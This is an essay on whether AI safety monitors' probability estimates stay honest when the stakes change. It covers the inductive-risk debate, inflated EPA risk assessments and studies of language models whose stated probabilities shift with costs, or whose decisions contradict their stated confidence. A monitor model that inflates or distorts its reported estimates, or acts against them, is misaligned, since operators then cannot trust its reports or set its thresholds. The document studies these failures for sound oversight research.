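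Some arithmetic supports Jeffrey's answer. If the monitor's estimate of 6% rests on only 100 past commands, the long-run rate could easily be 3% or 12%. A nervous analyst might report 12% to be safe, but doesn't have to. If rates of 3% and 9% are equally likely, the chance that the next command does damage is 6%, and that calculation doesn't use how bad a miss would be. The operator also doesn't need to know how uncertain the rate is to decide about this one command. The expected losses from blocking and from not blocking are both linear in the rate p, so only the average value of p matters.

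Rudner is right that someone has to decide when to stop gathering evidence, and how much harm a mistake would cause should influence that decision. A company might want 10,000 records before it relies on an estimate for commands that delete production databases, but only 100 for commands that delete scratch files. But asking for more records doesn't favour a higher or a lower estimate, unless the company stops collecting as soon as it gets a number it likes.

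### Choices inside the research

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to an earlier stage of research. Scientists make many uncertain choices before they have a result to report, and the people who use the result rarely hear about those choices.

Her main case is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. American regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review still disagreed despite having new classification standards, so they classified the slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that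 review.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous will make dioxins look more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation, while one who calls them all harmless may leave the public exposed. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee these consequences are obliged to consider them when deciding how much uncertainty to tolerate. She calls this an *indirect* role for values, and it is the only role she allows them. Values should never count as evidence, so a pathologist's wish to see a tumour must not count towards concluding that there is one.

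The same problem can arise in a monitor's records. Suppose that of 100 past commands, 4 clearly did damage and 92 clearly didn't. Nobody knows about the other 4, because the programmers never found out whether the deleted work existed elsewhere. A labeller worried about misses might count all four as damage, which gives an estimate of 0.08. A labeller worried about false alarms might count none of them, which gives 0.04. With a threshold of 0.048, the operator blocks the next such command in the first case and allows it in the second.

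A third option is for labellers to record how likely it is that each doubtful command did damage. If the chance is 50% for each of the four, they add up to 2 expected cases, and the estimate is 0.06. The operator can then account for the harm from a miss when setting the threshold. If the labeller has already accounted for it, the operator will count it twice, as the party organiser did with the inflated rain forecast. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* similarly objects to Douglas's position on the grounds that scientists should not weigh social consequences that policy makers will also weigh.

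Labellers who never see a monitor's scores can still push its probability estimate up by counting every doubtful case as harm. Hiding information helps more in a case Douglas considers, where pathologists read slides without knowing which rats received dioxins. If they lean towards calling doubtful growths cancerous, they will do so for dosed and undosed rats alike, and much of the error may cancel when they compare the two groups. Hiding the doses wouldn't have worked fully for the Dow slides, because the higher doses caused visible liver damage. A monitor's estimate is usually a plain frequency with no second group to subtract, so the error remains.

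### Fixing the question

People can agree on exactly what happened and still disagree about whether it was damage, for example when an agent deletes a branch that nobody would ever have opened again. A 50% label would make no sense here, because there is nothing left to find out. Somebody has to define damage, and that definition should be based on values. Reviewers who disagree about what is risky may disagree about the definition, the facts or both.

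The time window is a similar choice. If the records cover only the first hour after each command, they leave out damage that a colleague discovers a week later, so the estimate will be lower than if they covered a month. Neither estimate is wrong, because they cover different periods. An operator who cares about the whole month should ask for the monthly figure.

The weather studies also had to make such choices when they defined a wet day. A farmer might prefer a definition that requires more rain over a longer period. But once people agree on a definition, the chance of rain on Saturday is the same for a farmer who needs rain and a couple marrying outdoors.

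Analysts who agree on the definition, labels and time window can still reach different estimates, because they must also decide which past commands are similar enough to the current one. Two sensible choices might give 0.04 and 0.08. Douglas would have the analyst consider the consequences of error when making this choice. But when the evidence leaves a choice open, those consequences don't have to decide it. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, points out that a scientist could roll a die, and it is hard to say what moral view the scientist would then be adopting.

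If the outcomes eventually become known, the analyst has a better way to choose a method than rolling a die. The analyst can test both ways of choosing similar commands on old cases and keep the one with the better Brier score, which doesn't depend on how harmful a miss would be. If a harm has never happened, there are no old cases to test on, and a cautious person's choice of method may well reflect fear of the outcome. The analyst can still report both estimates and explain why they differ.

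### Scales and hedges

Even an analyst with a carefully considered belief may have to fit it into a fixed format. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion on these grounds. Her version requires only that scientists convert their beliefs into the form in which policy makers receive advice, not that they accept hypotheses outright. This conversion can err in either direction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scientist whose belief is around 90% has to choose between the two terms, and might choose according to which mistake would be worse.

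When a monitor's estimate is a single number, it can be rounded without a value judgment by reporting the nearest available number. Suppose the monitor can report only in tenths and its actual estimate is 0.06. Reporting 0.1 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0016, while reporting 0 worsens it by 0.0036, so 0.1 is the better report however bad a miss would be. The consequences of errors matter when someone designs the scale, because tenths are too coarse for an operator whose threshold is 0.048.

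Steele's argument is stronger when the belief isn't a single number. An analyst may be able to say only that the chance of damage is between 0.02 and 0.10, and no point on the scale is nearest to a range. Betz's solution is for scientists to report the range itself, show how the result varies with their assumptions, or state it conditionally ("if we count doubtful cases as damage, then..."). His model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding, from poorly known processes to variables with a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. On Betz's reading of the guidance, experts who can't agree on a range should give only an order of magnitude.

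In a later book, Douglas objected that scientists must still make a moral judgment about whether their account of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that they can keep weakening their claims until they are as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic, which nobody hesitates to rely on.

This reply works in principle, but each hedge makes the report less useful. "This command might do damage" is true of nearly every command, so an operator can't use it to trigger an automatic block. A range of 0.02 to 0.10 is more informative, but a threshold of 0.048 falls inside it, so the operator also needs a rule for ranges, such as acting on the upper end. A cautious operator could reasonably adopt that rule, but a monitor that reported only 0.10 would have applied it without the operator's knowledge.

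*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes an intermediate position, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported probabilities. A monitor for common coding mistakes might meet the first condition, since its operator can collect thousands of outcomes, but an estimate of the chance that a new model helps someone cause a catastrophe is far from meeting it.

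### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators faced a practical version of this debate in the early 1980s, after critics questioned federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report's first recommendation was to keep a clear conceptual distinction between *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm a substance does, and *risk management*, which decides what to do about it.

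The committee did not want to put the two jobs in separate agencies. The letter accompanying the study explained that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix. The committee also proposed that agencies publish a written assessment before deciding on a regulation, have outside scientists review the assessment and follow uniform guidelines, according to committee member D. Warner North in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993).

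Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, showed how easily risk management could get back into risk assessment. When the EPA estimated cancer risks, it usually resolved each uncertainty in favour of the higher figure. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. For its estimate of the greatest individual risk, it assumed that somebody spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It counted benign tumours in test animals along with malignant ones and used data from the most sensitive strain. Policy makers usually saw only the final "plausible upper bound".

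Each assumption might look prudent on its own, but the exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning solvent, analysts tried just two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

A monitor's developers could make the same mistake. Suppose they estimate the chance that a chat session leads to a successful cyberattack by multiplying four probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. To be cautious, they double their honest estimate of each probability.

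| Step | Honest estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The user intends an attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The model's answer would help | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The user goes on to attempt it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The attempt succeeds | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All four | 0.006 | 0.096 |

The cautious result is 16 times the honest one, although four different people may have chosen the four figures and none of them more than doubled a number. An operator with a threshold of 0.048 would block the session, even though the honest estimate is an eighth of the threshold. The operator believes a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but is in effect blocking at an honest probability of 1 in 336, as though a miss were 335 times as bad.

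Uneven caution also puts risks in the wrong order. Suppose the operator knows from thousands of records that, 3% of the time, a certain database command does as much harm as such an attack. This estimate is fairly certain, so caution barely changes it and the monitor reports 0.03. The monitor then ranks the chat session above the database command, although the command is five times as likely to cause harm. A constant shift in the odds, like the one that unequal blame can produce in rain forecasts, would not change the order.

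Nichols and Zeckhauser found this problem in the EPA's comparison of lead in petrol with benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from heavily exposed workers to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. The lead estimate for adult heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The benzene method tended to overstate the harm and the lead method left much of it out, so the estimates were not comparable.

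Caution can even lead to the more dangerous choice. In another of their examples, chemical A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing cancer each year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. Someone who compares the worst cases will choose A. But B's overall risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half of A's.

Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that assessors report the range of estimates and how likely each is to be correct, and that policy makers act on the average weighted by those likelihoods. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, policy makers can give each cancer death more weight. For a monitor, that means raising the weight w and leaving the probability p unchanged. They also warn that officials who learn that the estimates are inflated may start to discount them, as television viewers may do with rain forecasts.

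It is less clear how much real assessments overstated risk overall. The director of health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration argued in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* that Congress might be wrong to think that risk experts were too cautious. The lead estimate shows that assessments can also omit real harm. The 1983 recommendation to distinguish the two jobs was evidently not enough to keep them distinct, since complaints about mixing them continued. A 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said federal assessments still mixed policy judgments with science, and a later paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University made a similar criticism.

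### A weaker separation

Rudner's argument applies fully to a monitor that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Its developers must weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm themselves, and they should publish the ratio they used. For a monitor that reports probabilities, the argument shows that people with values choose what to measure and how thoroughly to investigate, but it doesn't show that the probability estimate has to rise with the harm a miss would do.

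Probability estimates can be kept separate from alarm thresholds without being entirely free of value judgments. Values may determine what is being estimated, including what counts as harm and over what period, but the penalty for a wrong estimate should not affect the estimate itself. Even when outcomes are too rare to check a monitor's estimates against, changing only the stakes can show whether they distort those estimates.

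## Whether language models change their stated probabilities when the stakes change

An experimenter can test a monitor for belief distortion by changing how bad each kind of mistake is while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose a language model gives a 6% chance of damage for the branch-deletion session. The experimenter then presents the same session twice more, once saying that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and once saying the reverse. The estimate stays at 6% if the monitor is undistorted, but otherwise it might rise to 15% when misses are worse and fall to 3% when false alarms are worse.

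A monitor can also keep its estimate steady but make a decision that doesn't fit it. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking a command is about 4.8%, so a monitor that states 6% and lets the command run has used the wrong threshold. The experimenter needs the stated probability as well as the decision, because the decision alone doesn't show whether the monitor distorted its estimate or used the wrong threshold. The two mistakes can also cancel out. A monitor that inflates 6% to 15%, but wrongly blocks only at 15% or above, still correctly blocks this command.

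### Six small models with and without costs

Yamin and colleagues ran a large version of this test in their work on coherent decision-making. They turned rows from 20 public datasets into 200 short written cases, ten from each dataset. Some cases concern loans or hospital readmissions, and others resemble a monitor's work, such as judging whether a website exists to steal passwords. For each case, they asked a model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning the stakes, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for a probability and a choice.

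The costs came in five pairs, ranging from a false alarm being ten times as bad as a miss to the reverse, so the correct threshold ranged from 0.909 down to 0.091. Each pair appeared in eight framings, including an offer of insurance against the event, an offer of a bet, and two that gave only the ratio between the costs or rewards. With two repetitions, each model received 16,000 decision prompts per style of prompting. The six models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

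Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model's answers vary even when nothing in the prompt has changed. Yamin and colleagues measured this variation by repeating prompts, and calculated the average change that it would produce by itself:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

Here σ_C is the spread of the probabilities stated with costs in view, and σ_A is the spread of those stated without. The division by 5 reflects the averaging of five answers, and √(2/π), about 0.8, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute change. They then removed the floor from the change they observed:

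excess = √(observed² − floor²).

If both spreads were 0.05, the floor would be 0.044. An observed change of 0.20 would then leave an excess of 0.195, so noise of that size couldn't account for the change.

The excess ranged from 0.16 to 0.24 when the models answered directly, and from 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned first or saw a worked example. Changes this large can easily reverse a decision. For example, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an estimate that rises from 0.05 to 0.25 crosses the alarm threshold even though the evidence is the same.

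When the same models decided without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same answer. The larger models did barely better than the smaller ones. Reasoning first reduced the share to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, but the others still contradicted their stated probabilities in 15% to 50% of decisions.

Some of the change in the probabilities may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the stakes. The direct prompts end with a blank labeled only "Probability" and don't repeat which event it refers to. A small model about to choose "hold" might fill in its confidence in that choice, which would count as both a distorted belief and a contradictory decision. This can't fully explain the changes, because they were about as large with the prompts that asked for reasoning, which did specify the event.

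The prices in some framings can also be evidence of how likely the event is. In the betting version with a threshold of 0.091, the bookmaker offers winnings of 1,000 on a stake of 100, and bookmakers offer such odds on events they think unlikely. A model that lowered its estimate on seeing those odds would be reasoning sensibly, but the measure would count the change as distortion. The framings that give only a ratio of costs avoid this problem. The published figures for the untrained models combine all eight framings, so they don't show how much of the change comes from models treating prices as evidence.

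### What fine-tuning repaired

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples. Each example gave the model's own average probability from the prompts without costs and the action that followed from it under the stated costs. They never used the real outcomes as targets. They aimed to teach a model to keep its estimate when costs appeared and to apply the right threshold to it.

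In models trained to answer directly, the excess change in the stated probability fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. New framings raised the excess by at most 0.02, but new subjects had a larger effect. On the five datasets kept out of training, the excess was two to three times as large as on familiar ones. This is a concern for monitoring because a developer can't list every kind of harm in advance.

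Learning to apply the costs transferred well to new subjects but poorly to new framings. When training had included nothing with a similar payoff structure, 16% to 43% of the direct decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Models trained to write out the calculation did better on familiar framings, and three of them got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong. But this training didn't always make the probabilities steadier. For the largest Gemma and Qwen models, asking the untrained model to reason first worked about as well.

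The untrained models also often failed to detect when a prompt left out one of the costs needed to calculate the threshold. When answering directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases.

Training a model to state the same probability whatever the stakes doesn't make that probability more accurate. If the model originally estimated 0.4 for every case, perfect training would teach it to keep stating 0.4. An operator would still need to check the estimates against outcomes.

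### Which way the probabilities move

The measure of distortion is an absolute change, so it can't show whether estimates shifted towards alarm. A model that raises half of its estimates by 0.2 and lowers the rest by 0.2 has the same average absolute change as one that raises all of them by 0.2, which is what a wet bias would look like.

Yamin and colleagues report no signed changes in their main text or appendix, but someone could calculate them from the data, because every case appears with all five pairs of costs. The calculation would take the average probability stated when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and subtract the average stated when a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. If the models followed the formula for the best report under unequal blame, a case with an honest probability of 0.30 would get 0.81 at one extreme and 0.04 at the other. A difference near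 zero would mean that costs change the estimates without consistently pushing them towards alarm. This comparison would also cancel out any effect of adding a decision to the prompt, because both sets of prompts contain one.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report how much a model's stated probability of harm rises or falls when only the stakes change. The closest is *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was "high" or "low". Adding a sentence that made misses and false alarms equally bad moved all four models towards "low". For the median patient, the odds that the model would choose "high" fell by between 22% and 68%.

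That shift is away from alarm, but it doesn't necessarily mean the models' probability estimates changed, because a label of "high" or "low" depends on both an estimate and a threshold. When costs weren't mentioned, the models had given a high-risk label to more than half of the patients who stayed free of diabetes. Adding a sentence about equal costs may simply have raised their threshold for that label.

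Liu and colleagues also checked whether the labels changed in the right direction when one kind of error became more serious relative to the other. A model should give more "high" labels when misses become more serious and fewer when false alarms do. They tested three wordings on each of four models, and only 2 of the 12 combinations passed when the severity ratio between the two errors rose from 2 to 20. Llama-3.1-70B passed with the original wording but failed with both paraphrases. In many combinations, the labels shifted the same way whichever error became more serious, as if the models were reacting to the size of the number and not to what it measured. A monitor that behaved like this might become less cautious after its operator told it that misses were more serious.

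The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations to separate patients who developed diabetes from those who didn't. The probes did about equally well with and without the costs in the prompt, with AUROCs of roughly 0.81 to 0.83, so the costs evidently didn't erase the information about risk. This doesn't rule out a wet bias, though, because raising every risk estimate by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged.

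In *OptimismBench* (2026), which did not vary the stakes, adding one sentence of positive context raised the estimates of two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, by 13 to 15 percentage points, and adding a negative sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. The tone of a prompt can therefore change stated probabilities substantially. A warning about catastrophic harm changes the tone as well as the stakes, so a careful test should describe the stakes in neutral language.

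*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models don't generally change their stated probabilities when the stakes change. In the study, models could answer exam questions or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned nothing and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. As that penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points, the models' average stated confidence in their answers hardly changed.

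Confidence on individual questions could still have changed a lot, because increases on some could cancel decreases on others. The result also concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is right, which may not behave like its estimate that a stranger's session is harmful. Still, if a high penalty generally made models exaggerate the chance of a bad outcome, their confidence should have fallen overall, and it didn't.

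### Acting against a stated probability

In the same experiment, the models' decisions were much worse than their confidence estimates. If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering is worthwhile only when the answer has at least a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being right, which is about 99% for a penalty of 100 points. Wang and colleagues found that the models still answered almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. It should have abstained from most questions, but its choices matched its own confidence only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

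A simple program that applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence did better than the models themselves. For GPT-5-nano, it reduced the average loss, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from 0.688 to 0.004. It did this mostly by abstaining, so the result is not evidence that the stated confidence was accurate.

Language models can fail to apply a threshold correctly even when the prompt supplies the probability. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt included the model's own answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold for giving it. For instance, if the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

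Moon scored the response on a scale from 0, where the model ignores the threshold, to 1, where it follows the rule exactly. The average was 0.037. The scale is strict, since a model that became gradually more likely to answer as the probability rose could score only about 0.22, even with its thresholds in the right places. The average is still far below that. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but neither changed its behaviour much when it had to judge its own answers without a supplied probability.

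The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. In Moon's main experiment, a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have raised it. An operator who saw the models abstain so often might have concluded that they were following a strict threshold.

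Without that line, some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, on as many as 40% of questions. No model with a fixed probability for each answer could do this while following the rule. Moon notes that the threshold itself might have changed the model's beliefs, which would be a form of belief distortion, but random variation in the decisions could also be responsible. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't record a probability at each threshold.

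Betting shows the gap between stated probabilities and actions more clearly. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probability of future events, then showed them prediction market odds and asked them to bet. No model chose the side favoured by its stated probability in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models usually chose the opposite side. Most models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

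The market's odds were new evidence, and a sensible bettor might adjust their estimate partway towards them. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market's odds imply 50%, an adjusted estimate of 60% would still favour betting on the event. Deference to the market could therefore explain small bets or no bets, but not bets on the opposite side.

Good calibration didn't guarantee consistent behaviour. Pal and colleagues also tested whether models looked things up when unsure and stood by confident answers when a user objected. Across their experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. An operator who has checked a monitor's probabilities against outcomes still has to check separately that its decisions follow from those probabilities.

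A model's decisions can contain information that its stated probability leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four kinds of medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a stated probability includes everything the model has inferred about a patient, knowing the model's decision in addition to the probability should not improve predictions of the diagnosis. The decisions did improve predictions, although only slightly for the strongest models.

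A model's decision can also influence the probability it states. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o's numerical confidence on factual questions predicted whether it would answer or abstain (AUROC 0.82) better than it predicted whether the model was correct (AUROC 0.60). One possible reason is that the model states a confidence that suits a choice it is already inclined to make. If monitors do the same, a monitor may state a high probability because it is already inclined to block.

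### More capable models

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and more capable ones look considerably more coherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on three subjects, with 500 cases per subject and 16 prompts per case. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, which players in the party game Werewolf were the werewolf, and how social science experiments would turn out. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of those 13 specified a threshold, penalties for the two kinds of error, or a bet, with misses weighted between 2 and 19 times as heavily as false alarms.

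Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers about each case to infer a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. If a model's estimate changed unpredictably whenever the stakes changed, one number would predict its answers poorly. For the most capable models, the number predicted the answers well, ranking pairs of them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers. Both the inferred number and the stated probability were much less useful for weaker models.

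This is good evidence against erratic distortion in the best models, but it could miss a uniform wet bias. Smolin and Wilder's main model of a decision is

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of the belief),

with separate values of a and b for each prompt. Suppose that high stakes double a model's odds of harm in every case. The log-odds of the belief then rise by ln 2, and the formula absorbs the change by raising a by b × ln 2. The predictions are just as good as before. The doubling shows up only as a lower threshold, exactly as if the model had become more cautious about acting.

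Smolin and Wilder compared the thresholds they inferred with the ones the prompts implied. Of the three models they plotted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following instructions. This is somewhat reassuring, because a large uniform inflation of its probabilities would have pulled its thresholds well below the instructed values, unless another error offset it. Weaker models departed further from the instructions and often needed a higher probability to act when acting meant placing a bet.

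The emergency-triage study by Yamin and colleagues has the same ambiguity. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs, then asked separately for a decision. They used both answers to calculate the cost ratio that best explained each model's behaviour. This builds on *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which divides a model's losses between mistaken beliefs and misaligned preferences.

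That division assumes that the model decides using the probability it stated when the prompt mentioned no costs. Suppose a prompt says that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the costs lead the model to double its odds before it decides. It will then refer patients whose probability it originally put as low as 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the researchers will calculate a cost ratio of 20. They would get the same result from a model that kept its estimate but gave misses twice the weight it should. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers would need to ask for the probability again in a prompt that states the costs.

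The ratios varied widely when the prompt gave no costs. Yamin and colleagues tested six models at three levels of reasoning and found defaults from moderately to strongly averse to missed emergencies. Even the same model's ratio differed between levels. ChatGPT Health, the consumer service, was at the opposite extreme and caught only 48% of emergencies. With long reasoning and no stated costs, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. All of these models ranked patients well, so good ranking did not determine how cautious they were.

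Stating the stakes usually helped. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, particularly at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded when they couldn't reason first, much like the small models in Moon's experiments. Generally, 80% to 100% of a model's decisions fitted a single threshold on its own stated probabilities, whereas the small models contradicted themselves up to half the time.

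Smolin and Wilder also had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the passages. A tester who asks once with the stakes stated and once without may therefore mistake the effect of a different line of reasoning for an effect of the stakes. Repeating both prompts many times and comparing the averages guards against this.

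### Hedging and wet bias

A model can also overstate small risks because it avoids extreme numbers. This *hedging* pulls every probability towards 50%, so it raises low estimates and lowers high ones. A wet bias, by contrast, raises the probability of the bad outcome whether the original estimate was low or high. The table compares a hedging forecaster, who roughly halves the log-odds, with a wet-biased one, who multiplies the odds by 4.3, as in the earlier model of the Weather Channel.

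| Honest probability | After hedging | After a wet bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 66% | 95% |

Both forecasters say 20% for an event with a 5.5% chance. The hedging forecaster gives the higher estimate for rarer events and the lower one for likelier events. An honest 1%, for example, becomes about 10% after hedging and about 4% after a wet bias. Most sessions that an AI monitor reads are harmless, so nearly all of its honest estimates should be low. Both habits inflate low estimates, so a record of past sessions may not reveal which habit is at work, but changing how bad misses and false alarms are would reveal it. The hedging forecaster would still say 20% for the event with a 5.5% chance. A forecaster that adjusts its estimates to the blame for each kind of error would say 5.5% if misses and false alarms were equally bad, and about 1.3% if false alarms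 were 4.3 times as bad as misses.

Models can hedge their probabilities without being told the stakes. In the triage study, the weaker models kept their probabilities within a narrow range, although the prompts asking for them didn't mention costs. An operator who saw such a model give a healthy patient a 20% chance of an emergency might wrongly conclude that the model had raised its estimate to avoid missing one.

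Forecasting agents sometimes discount their own calculations for reasons that fit neither pattern. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent forecasting whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which implies about 1.34 million ballots. It called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

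Doubting the ratio was reasonable, since 1.34 million is only just above the line. But doubt about a calculation that narrowly favours "yes" should leave the forecast near 50%, and the agent's forecast was well below that. FutureSearch compares the behaviour to a forecasting adage, "things don't happen". The agent gave similarly low chances to a United Nations ceasefire resolution (8%) and to direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments (10%), and both happened. If these errors are part of a pattern, it is closer to a dry bias than a wet one. However, the agent also gave an 85% chance to a large fall in the Argentine peso, which did not occur.

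These cases come from an audit of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, about one in ten events forecast at 10% will happen, and an audit of its worst forecasts would pick out those cases. The election forecast is stronger evidence of a fault because the agent's answer doesn't match its own arithmetic, which can be checked without knowing the result. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence may have made the model reluctant to state justified conclusions. None of the forecasts specified consequences for errors, so the examples provide no evidence about how the agent would respond to higher stakes.

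## Whether scores from AI safety classifiers are probabilities

High stakes can distort a monitor's probability estimate only if the monitor produces one. Many monitors output a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but may not be one. An operator who sees a score of 0.9 might expect nine in ten such cases to be harmful, when the true share could be one in a hundred. This gap can exist even if nobody raised the scores for fear of missing a harmful case.

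### Where the numbers come from

Before a typical guard model writes its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers rescale the probabilities of the two verdicts to add up to 1 and use the result for "unsafe" as the score. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

That score is the probability the model assigns to a word. Training usually uses a logarithmic penalty, a strictly proper scoring rule, so in principle the model learns accurate probabilities for its training examples. To read the score as a probability of harm, an operator also needs correct labels on those examples and traffic that resembles them, including in how often harm occurs. A large model can also memorise its training examples and give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for all of them, and its probabilities for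 new examples can then be too extreme.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard model that works differently. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is

s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe),

which it converts into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The conversion is correct only if half of all texts are unsafe, an assumption that Lek and colleagues state openly. A text that is nine times as likely under "unsafe" then gets 0.9. If only 1 text in 1,000 were unsafe, the right answer would be about 0.009.

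A general-purpose model can produce a risk rating from 0 to 100 on request, but nothing in this process makes a rating of 70 correspond to a frequency of 70%. To treat the ratings as probabilities, the request would have to specify an event that can be checked later, such as "this command deletes work that exists nowhere else", and an evaluator would have to compare the ratings with what happened. A request to "rate the risk" specifies no event, so the rating may reflect how bad the harm would be instead of how likely it is.

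A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Like a guard model's score, this number can be a probability if the training data had correct labels and the right share of harmful examples. Developers often change that share so the probe learns enough about a rare class. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of probes for checking language models' reasoning, repeats examples of the rarer class for one probe and gives them extra weight for another. It therefore calls the outputs scores and reports no calibration figures.

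An operator can still set an alarm threshold on a score that is not a probability, and Gao describes when independent harmless cases can be used to certify the threshold's false-alarm rate. But the rule of acting at a threshold of 1/(1 + w) applies only to probabilities.

### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the usual measure of how far scores are from being probabilities. To compute it, an evaluator sorts cases into bins by score, finds the gap between each bin's average score and the share of its cases that were harmful, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Here is an invented example with 1,000 sessions.

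| Score | Sessions | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.028 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 0.120 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12. Many papers use a variant of ECE that compares a classifier's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right, so a score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe".

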